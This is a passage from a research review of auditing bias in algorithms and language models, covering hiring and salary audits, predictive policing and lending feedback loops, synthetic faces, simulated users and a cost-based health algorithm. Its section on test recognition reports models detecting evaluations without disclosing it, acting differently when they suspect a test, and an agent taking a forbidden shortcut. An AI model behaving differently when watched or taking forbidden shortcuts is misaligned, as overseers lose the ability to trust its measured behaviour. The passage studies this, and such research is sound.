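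The written recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, mostly because the models repeated words that the researchers had put in the résumés. When the descriptions stayed the same, changing the name, title and pronouns made a significant difference in only one of 16 comparisons, in which the man got fewer assertive adjectives. An auditor who looked only at the recommendations would have missed the salary bias.

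In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B passed women for a phone screen slightly more often than men, but here it estimated lower salaries for women. Although the two studies also used different prompts and profiles, a model may well favor women for phone screens and still suggest higher pay for men.

Telling a model that it had fairness training did not reliably reduce the salary gap. The senior expert's gap was significantly smaller than the regular recruiter's in 7 of 15 comparisons and larger in 2.

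The results for race varied from model to model and are harder to interpret. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' groups, the models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but only 48 percent of the Native American versions and 8 percent of the white ones. Comparing a group with white candidates therefore mostly meant comparing it with candidates of no apparent race. Some differences also came from how the researchers ran the models. Llama's answers as senior expert for Native American and white candidates came from a separate run, with a median salary of $66,200 compared with $108,000 for the other groups.

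All five models belong to generations from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the products employers can buy in late 2026. They also apply only if employers use models in roughly this way, and the prompts named no vacancy, budget or rival candidates. An employer could check whether the results hold for its own use by repeating the experiment with its own prompts and job descriptions, or by running past applications through the vendor's model.

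### Decisions that change later data

Many decisions produce the records that software later learns from. A lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and police find more crime where they patrol more. Researchers study these effects by simulating a population and running the software on it repeatedly.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, where crime is equally common. Police have 100 shifts a week, and in either district an officer finds a crime on half of the shifts. Because police patrolled North more heavily in the past, the records contain 60 crimes in North and 40 in South.

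1. The software sends all 100 shifts to the district with more recorded crime, which is North.
2. Officers record 50 crimes there and none in South.
3. The records now show 110 crimes in North and 40 in South, so North's share has risen from 60 to 73 percent.
4. The software sends everyone to North again, and its share rises to 80 percent, then 84.

If the software divided the shifts in proportion to the records instead, officers would record 30 more crimes in North and 20 more in South. The totals would be 90 and 60, so North's share would stay at 60 percent and the error would neither grow nor shrink.

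In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this kind of loop for Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was about equal across racial groups, yet police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

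Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas exceeded the rate elsewhere by more and more.

The comparison with actual drug use assumes that people mostly use drugs near home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption by noting that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. The feedback loop does not depend on the assumption, because extra records raise the forecast even if the original records are accurate, but it does depend on the 20 percent increase in recorded crime that the researchers chose. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had made for police.

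Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. They imagine an urn in which each ball stands for a crime recorded in district A or district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits that district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball for the same district. Let *n* be the number of balls for a district and λ the chance of finding a crime on one visit. The next ball added will be for district A with probability

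n_A λ_A/(n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

To learn the true crime rates, the police would need new balls to arrive in the proportion λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), without the *n*. Because the old records determine where officers look, they also influence what officers find. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting records. If one rate is even slightly higher, such as 11 percent against 10 percent in Ensign and colleagues' example, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

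With rates that close, the split between districts shifts very slowly. If both start with 100 records, it would take roughly 14,000 recorded crimes on average for the split to reach 60 to 40, or more than 350 years of daily visits by one officer. The loop runs much faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, gradually removing old records. Over 1,000 days, the urn model moved toward sending every patrol to one district, although that district had only 57 percent of their combined estimated crime.

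They also propose correcting the forecasts by discarding a share of each district's new records equal to the share of police shifts spent there. In the invented city, with shifts split 60 to 40, the police would discard 60 percent of the 30 new crimes in North and 40 percent of the 20 in South. That leaves 12 in each, which reflects the equal crime in the two districts. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts settled close to the true rates. The method cannot help a district that police never visit, and it may fail if residents of some areas report fewer of the crimes they suffer.

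A field experiment in Los Angeles provides a partial check on these simulations. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, drew the map, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the areas the algorithm picked as in those the analyst picked, but the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

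This result does not refute the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas police discover much drug crime themselves. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same places, so any bias that built up in the shared crime records would have affected both. The experiment also could not show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and independent reviews are scarce because, according to The Markup, the companies have not released their raw data.

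A feedback loop can also disadvantage the group that people expect it to benefit. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime records and found feedback loops in 300-day simulations, but patrols mostly concentrated in white neighborhoods, especially downtown.

Lending decisions affect borrowers as well as the data. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a simulation by Google researchers in which two groups start with different credit scores. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and the lender uses the new scores for its next decisions. One simulated lender maximized profit, and another did so while following *equality of opportunity*, which requires lending to the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group.

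The second lender gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, partly by accepting lower scores. More of those borrowers defaulted, and the gap in average credit scores grew wider than under the first lender. Extra loans can lower average scores because a default can subtract more points than a repayment adds. If repaying adds 10 points and defaulting subtracts 30, a loan to someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying changes their expected score by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 points. Whether the group is better off depends on how one weighs access to credit against credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) had studied the same problem for a single round of loans.

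The Google simulation also showed that a lender can be unfair overall even if it is fair every year. Suppose it lends to half of the creditworthy applicants in each group in a bad year and to 90 percent in a good one. If the first group has 100 such applicants in the bad year and 900 in the good year, 86 percent of them get loans over the two years. If the second group has 900 and 100, only 54 percent do.

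*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) is less favorable to equality of opportunity. In its simulation, where the population reacts to the lender, rules of this kind left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loan, and the disadvantaged group's access shrank over time. The two simulations make different assumptions about how people and scores respond, and neither result is a forecast for a real bank. *FairSense* (2025) calls its simulations of lending and policing a kind of "what-if" analysis, whose validity depends on the model of the environment.

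Researchers can compare the assumed changes in score with real credit histories, and rerun the simulation with other values to see whether the conclusion still holds. A small change reverses the conclusion of the calculation above. If a default lowers the score by 20 points instead of 30, the same loan raises the expected score by one point.

### Synthetic faces

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used portraits of members of parliament in Africa and Scandinavia to test three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs. They reported that the programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues noted that almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so the programs might have been reacting to hair length instead of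 skin color. Researchers could not tell which from the portraits, because nobody can photograph the same woman with a different skin tone.

They therefore generated faces with software that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They made 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for skin tone, hair length, perceived gender and other traits. They used the ratings to work out which changes to the numbers altered each trait. They could then start from one face and produce a matched set of eight, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 such sets.

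Changing one trait could also change others. Shortening the hair made a face look more masculine, because short hair and masculine features tended to occur together in the faces the software was trained on. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed much of this effect by adjusting each change to keep their estimates of the other traits the same. Even so, lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, and turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings.

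To handle such side effects, the researchers had five people rate every new image for each trait, and treated those ratings, rather than the traits the software was supposed to produce, as the truth. They discarded ambiguous or fake-looking images and adjusted the results statistically for the remaining differences. Online workers supplied all of the project's roughly 520,000 ratings in about ten hours.

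Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers they had trained. On the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while errors were more common for women, especially those with short hair. Based on the synthetic results, a developer would repair the software by adding more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, not just more pictures of dark-skinned women.

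The earrings weaken this conclusion. No one had rated the images for earrings, so the adjustment could not account for them. If earrings made the classifiers more likely to label a face as a woman's, they would have reduced the errors on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The face generator was also trained mostly on white faces and may have produced too narrow a range of dark-skinned ones. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which sells face-analysis software, though they did not test any commercial product. The classifiers still made more errors on dark-skinned women in the portraits, whatever the cause.

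Face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, is harder to test this way because a synthetic face has no true identity. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) instead asked people to judge whether two synthetic images showed the same person, collecting 555,000 ratings for 48,000 pairs.

All these tests assume that the altered image differs from the original only in ways the researchers intended or measured. Human raters can check a list of traits, but someone also has to look for changes that nobody thought to include. Photographs of real people, matched for hair length, age and lighting, would provide a further check. Street scenes need similar care because changing a pedestrian's skin tone also changes how clearly they stand out from the background.

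### Simulated users

A model may treat two people alike in its first answer and differently by the tenth, for example by giving up sooner on one of them. Studying this with volunteers is slow. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports conversations averaging more than seven turns and lasting over 20 minutes. Auditors can save time by having a second language model play the user.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses this method to evaluate how AI models affect people. Each scenario specifies moves that the simulated user must make at certain points. Before every message, the simulator plans how to get from the model's last reply to the next move, so conversations can differ between models while including the same moves. To choose a simulator, five in-house experts rated the realism of six candidates in ten scenarios without knowing which was which. Another model checked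 whether the conversations had covered their objectives.

An auditor could test for bias by running the same scenario twice, keeping the user's goal the same and changing only the demographic details. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) includes a prompt that would suit this test, with separate places for the user's goal, demographic details and the conversation so far.

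But the simulator may change much more than the user's age. Suppose the model under test answers 90 percent of detailed questions well and 60 percent of vague ones. If the simulator writes detailed questions 80 percent of the time when playing a young user and 50 percent when playing an old one, the model will answer 84 percent of the young user's questions well and 75 percent of the old user's. The audit would show a nine-point gap even though the user's age does not affect how well the model answers a given question. If older people really do ask vaguer questions, the model serves them worse, which could be a disparate impact. Otherwise, the gap comes from the simulator's stereotype.

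Simulated users often imitate real ones poorly. *SimulatorArena* found them noticeably wordier and more polite. The choice of simulator also affects the assistant's scores. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), an AI assistant performed worse when UserLM-8b simulated the user than when GPT-4o did, because UserLM-8b's conversations were more varied and harder to handle. An audit with fluent, patient simulated users could therefore miss a bias against people who write tersely or make many mistakes.

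Auditors can compare simulated users with real ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has a model judge how closely a simulated user's messages match a real user's in spelling, slang, length and number of turns, among other things. In a bias audit, auditors have to make this comparison separately for each group, since a simulator could imitate young users well and old ones badly. Ma (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, proposes checking simulators themselves for demographic bias and recording why a simulated user made each choice.

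An auditor can also send both users' messages from a fixed script, changing only the stated age. If the gap disappears, the simulator's way of writing probably caused it. But a script cannot respond to what the model says, so it may miss bias that develops during a conversation. The model may also recognize either kind of conversation as a test. A smaller study with real older and younger users would show whether the gap exists outside the simulation.

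## Why audits of language models disagree

Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that language models favor women and ethnic minorities when assessing job candidates. Alejandro Salinas and colleagues ran similar tests on an overlapping set of models and found bias against the same groups. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight audits of this kind. Two found that models favored disadvantaged groups, four found that models penalized them, and two found a mixture.

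Different teams have reported bias in opposite directions even when testing the same model, GPT-3.5. In one 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favored women when choosing from a list of candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when judging one candidate at a time.

These audits differ in their models, cues, questions and prompts all at once, so comparing their results can't show which differences made them disagree. More recent studies have varied some of these features separately.

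### Older models and different cues

Audits disagree partly because they test models of different ages. In the fourteen-model hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model favored white names and most of its successors favored Black ones. Similarly, Young and Matthews write that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and gender, whereas a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no such effect. But Gaebler's and Salinas's teams got different results even though they tested some of the same models, so model age doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

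Audits can also disagree because they use different cues to signal the same group. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that such cues had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. In the best-known example, models have reacted badly to African American English but favorably to explicit mentions of Black people.

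Two names meant to signal the same group can give different results. Young and Matthews had Google's Gemma 3 12B rate the pain of invented patients from 0 to 10. The two white men were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Patients of other races or the other sex scored 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported the effect of one name as a small bias against white men.

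### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk suspected that the form of the question explained much of the disagreement. He wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns, and added names that signaled four races and two sexes. He then gave 14 models three tasks: rate the priority of a single appeal from 1 to 5, rank several appeals, and divide $10,000 among them.

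When models rated appeals one at a time, appeals with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names, Hispanic names 0.06 higher and Asian names 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind white ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones. So the bias clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and their disadvantage in the rankings was tiny, equivalent to dropping one place in about 15 rankings.

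In the third task, models divided money among four claimants, with an equal share being $2,500 each. In what Lukk calls *transparent* requests, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the median model divided the money equally every time. (Grok 4.20 was the main exception, doing so in only about a third of the requests that varied race.) In *disguised* requests, each name came with a different story, so that no single request looked like a test. Lukk balanced the stories across the whole set so that he could still separate the effect of the name. The median model divided the money equally in only 2 percent of the disguised requests that varied race, and the average racial gap rose to $121, from $36 in the transparent requests.

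Lukk concludes that audits with matched applications understate bias. The dollar figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because he averaged the absolute size of each model's gap. If one model gave white claimants $50 more and another gave them $50 less, the average would be $50, not zero. An equal split always leaves a gap of zero, but chance will produce some gap in any model whose awards vary from story to story, so part of the $121 is probably noise.

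The reason a person needed money mattered much more than the name. Models gave $469 more on average to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had caused it. People in the second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem such as heavy drinking. These effects had the same direction in all three tasks.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and medicine

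In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They wrote 12 invented applications in each of three domains (hiring, lending and emergency medicine) and paired each application with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. Five models judged them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including later checks.

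Like Lukk, they disguised some of the comparisons. Each disguised request contained four applications of different quality under names of four races. Across the 150 requests in each domain, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list, so any difference in average rank would come from the names or from chance. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the researchers also made placebo requests, which mixed applications of different quality in the same way but took all four names from one group.

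Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring would change direction between ratings and rankings. They found no sign that it did, though the test alone was too imprecise to rule out a reversal. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three formats and three domains. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

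The models scored Black names 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the gap Lukk found in aid appeals. Each result would have been statistically significant on its own, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in these figures. When the models gave yes-or-no answers, they shortlisted about 56 percent of job applicants. The rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names, a difference that chance could easily explain.

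The effects that the study can rule out depend on the format and the domain. In all three domains, the ratings rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. For rankings, the planned hiring sample was too small, so the researchers added 600 disguised requests, for a total of 750. That was enough to rule out a penalty in hiring as large as Lukk's 0.067 places. They did not enlarge the ranking samples for lending and emergency medicine, where the audit would probably miss a penalty of that size.

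The hiring result also doesn't match Lukk's finding exactly. Lukk found the 0.067 gap for Asian claimants and no ranking penalty for Black ones. The result from the 750 requests, which is the most precise evidence in the study, compares Black names with white ones.

The full results for the disparities that Vohra and Ravikiran planted in the emergency rankings show how large a bias their analysis could detect.

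| Planted disparity (places) | Estimate (places) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's 0.067 falls between the two smaller disparities, so this check shows only that the audit would have caught a much larger bias.

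The two studies also asked for rankings differently. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, because a model that must order identical applications has to choose arbitrarily. By their account, the earlier audits forced an order, which may explain some of Lukk's reversal. They also ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. Asian claimants came 0.064 places behind white ones in the rankings, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher in the ratings. Both gaps were in the same direction as Lukk's but could be due to chance. The reversal may be caused by something about the aid appeals, or it may not be a stable effect.

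### Order in the list and unequal applications

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised requests, candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. In standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings (0.094 compared with 0.049), although the difference could be due to chance. If an auditor always listed the white candidate first, a model that ignored names would appear to favor white names by about 0.11 places, an error that rotating the order prevents.

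A less obvious mistake appeared in one of the researchers' own checks. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applications, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. But the schedule that matched names to applications had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. Once the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points. An error like this can easily go unnoticed when software assigns thousands of combinations, and it would have produced an apparent racial gap several times larger than any real one in the study.

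### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were a few sentences long and named no employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a more detailed prompt changes the result. They had models screen real résumés from information technology, with names that signaled race and sex. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts included no further detail, the gaps by race and sex were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

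The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and the gaps for some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

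When the three commercial models had to reason before they answered, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. It may have come back because a stricter standard puts more candidates close to the cut-off, where a slight preference is enough to change the answer. For the top-10-percent test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

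The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to be the main cause. Every prompt contained an anti-discrimination instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether the company details would have had the same effect without one. A model told not to discriminate might overcorrect, especially when the prompt resembles real hiring.

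Reading the models' written reasoning without comparing their decisions would not have revealed the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher, and changing the race or sex cue reversed its decision on 63 résumés. Its reasoning about those résumés never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and listed membership in a college's alumni network instead. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college could suggest many things besides race. The researchers had used a separate set of prompts to find the internal patterns that distinguish Black from white people, though, and neutralizing those patterns removed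 most of the college gap too, which is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models but with bare prompts, so their null result doesn't contradict the 12-point gaps. It also doesn't show whether the newer models would be neutral if an employer added its own company description.

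### A medical case

Doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than white patients. A model that learned from medical writing could repeat this pattern. The few earlier audits of pain treatment had mostly tested old models or stated the patient's race outright. Young and Matthews suspected that models might treat patients equally when a prompt stated their race but not when only a name suggested it.

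In the larger of their two studies, from November 2026, the researchers tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each of which was one model at one setting, such as with reasoning switched on. Most configurations assessed 50 cases written by a clinician and six that the researchers had drafted with a language model. Each patient appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Each version appeared twice, once with race and sex stated and once with a name instead. The models rated the pain and decided about opioids, and the researchers compared each version with the white male version of the same case.

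The models did not repeat the human pattern under either cue. No comparison was statistically significant after correction across the whole study, and only 25 of the 1,386 had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Six were significant under a more lenient correction applied separately to each set of seven comparisons. All six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men, and Reflection AI's Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's difference in pain ratings for Black men was almost as large when names signaled race (0.140 points) as when the prompt stated it (0.147 points).

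On the clinician's cases, the data rule out any difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. For offering an opioid, they rule out only differences larger than 16 percentage points, which is a wide margin for a decision about whether someone gets strong pain relief. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent.

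### Whether models behave better when they recognize a test

*Test recognition* means that a model identifies a request as a test, which may change its answer. It could explain why Lukk's models divided money equally only when the comparison was obvious. If so, audits that use plain matched pairs measure how models behave when they identify a request as a test.

In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. The model either chose from a list of options or answered in its own words. The table shows the results for the four kinds of ranking request.

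| How the four applications differed | Gave all four equal ranks (%) | Chose "fairness test" from a list (%) | Called it a fairness or bias test unprompted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in names, one for each race | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| In a hobby or neighborhood, with names from one group | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| In quality, with names of four races (disguised) | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| In quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 0 | 74 | 5 |

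The models clearly label an obvious comparison as a test. Having them choose from a list of options exaggerates how often they detect a disguised one, because they chose "fairness test" even more often for the placebo requests, which contained no racial comparison. When they answered in their own words, they almost never called a disguised request a test.

But these results don't show that recognizing a test causes equal treatment. In the control, shown in the table's second row, four applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and the models also ranked them equally every time. Equal ranks are the sensible answer when the applications are equally good and the instructions allow ties. But the models called these requests fairness tests just as often, so recognition could still be responsible in both cases. Identical content and recognition always occurred together, so the experiment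 could not separate their effects.

Lukk's own control is less informative. When appeals differed only in why the person needed money, models divided the money equally just 3 percent of the time, although the comparison was equally obvious. He takes this to mean that the equal splits were specific to race and gender. However, many people think the cause of someone's hardship is a good reason to give more or less, and few think that about a name, so an impartial judge might have followed the same pattern. Lukk acknowledges that equal treatment may be correct when only the names differ.

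Asking models what they noticed also has limits. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The 2 percent for disguised requests may therefore be too low. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced its actions. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little on how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior. That audit concerned safety rather than bias, but auditors can no longer assume that a new model will treat an artificial request as real.

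To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to change what the model believes and keep the task the same. Some have done this with AI agents that carry out long tasks. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), telling agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the evaluation was testing had a large effect, but true and false descriptions had opposite effects. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which models were told that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. This reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to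 53 percent.

If hiring models react in the same way, an obvious comparison of names is a bad test because it reveals what the auditor is looking for. An auditor could check this by taking a set of disguised requests and adding a sentence to half of them that identifies the request as a test of racial fairness. If the racial gaps shrink in that half, recognizing a test affects the models' decisions. Neither Lukk nor Vohra and Ravikiran made this comparison, so the effect of recognition on bias audits is still unknown.

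Test recognition probably affects audits least when they show the model one application at a time. No model in Vohra and Ravikiran's study identified a single application as a fairness test without prompting, although Gemini 3.1 Pro picked that option from a list 96 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues used single applications, so test recognition is a less likely explanation for their results than for Lukk's equal splits.

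### What a sound audit needs

Auditors should test the model as the employer or hospital uses it, with the same version, prompt, company text, output format and reasoning setting. Young and Matthews found that switching reasoning on made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often, whoever the patient was. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared or disappeared depending on a few sentences in the prompt. If the software both scores and ranks applicants, the auditor has to test both, because finding no bias in the scores is only weak evidence that the rankings are unbiased.

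The test also has to leave the model a real decision to make. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of their four models copied it every time. The audit would have found perfect equality without showing how the models judge pain, so the researchers removed the rating. A similar problem arises when a model answers yes for almost everyone. Nine of the 17 configurations that assessed the clinician's cases offered opioids in at least 95 percent of their answers for white men, which left almost no room for other patients to receive them more often. Auditors can deal with this by including borderline cases, where a small preference would change the outcome.

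Auditors should use several names for each group and repeat the analysis leaving out one name at a time. If candidates appear together, each group should come first equally often and have applications of the same average quality, including in any subset analyzed separately. Auditors should also include some requests with no difference that matters, to measure how much the results vary by chance, and others with a planted disparity about as large as the smallest bias they want to rule out. For Lukk's ranking gap, they would need to plant a disparity of 0.067 places rather than 0.50 and use a sample large enough to detect it.

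Auditors should choose the main comparison and the margin for an equivalence test before collecting data. They should also report every format they tested, including those with null results. Otherwise, an auditor who tried a rating, a ranking and a yes-or-no question could publish only the one that gave the result they wanted. Cost is rarely a good reason to test only one configuration, since Young and Matthews paid $14.68 in API charges for the answers they analyzed.

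## Bias that changing the protected attribute cannot reveal

Even a careful audit that changes the protected attribute can clear software that puts a group at a disadvantage. For example, a program that rejects anyone with a long career break rejects more women. Such software doesn't respond to the protected attribute and may never receive it, but it relies on proxies or predicts the wrong thing. To find the bias, researchers usually have to compare the software's decisions with what happened to real people.

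### A firm that never asks where applicants were born

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to hire drivers. The software learned from past decisions by the firm's managers, who always preferred applicants with a local high school diploma, so it hires everyone who has one and nobody else. It has no access to applicants' names or countries of birth. But 60 of the 100 native-born applicants have the diploma, compared with 30 of the 100 immigrants. Suppose also that half of the applicants in each group would make good drivers, and that those with the diploma are no more likely to than those without.

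| | Native-born applicants | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma, hired | 60 | 30 |
| No diploma, rejected | 40 | 70 |
| Good drivers hired | 30 | 15 |
| Good drivers rejected | 20 | 35 |

The software hires 30 of the 50 good native-born drivers but only 15 of the 50 good immigrant ones. An auditor who changes the name or birthplace on every application will find that no decision changes. Checking the software's accuracy won't reveal the bias either. The firm wanted good drivers but set the managers' choices as the software's target, and the software predicts those choices perfectly.

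A language model can find proxies for race and sex in almost any text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. After they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, language models could still accurately infer both from the remaining text. Removing these signs made little difference to the impact ratios. The ratios don't prove bias, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications. But if an employer hides names from a model, a test that swaps names will find no bias, even if the model responds to proxies in the rest of the application.

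### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known real case comes from US health care. Hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program.

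At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm scored patients by how much it predicted they would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm ranked them as less needy than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less because poverty makes it harder to get care, they have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently.

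An auditor could not have found this by changing a patient's race, because the algorithm did not use race as an input. The researchers found it by linking the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

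| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

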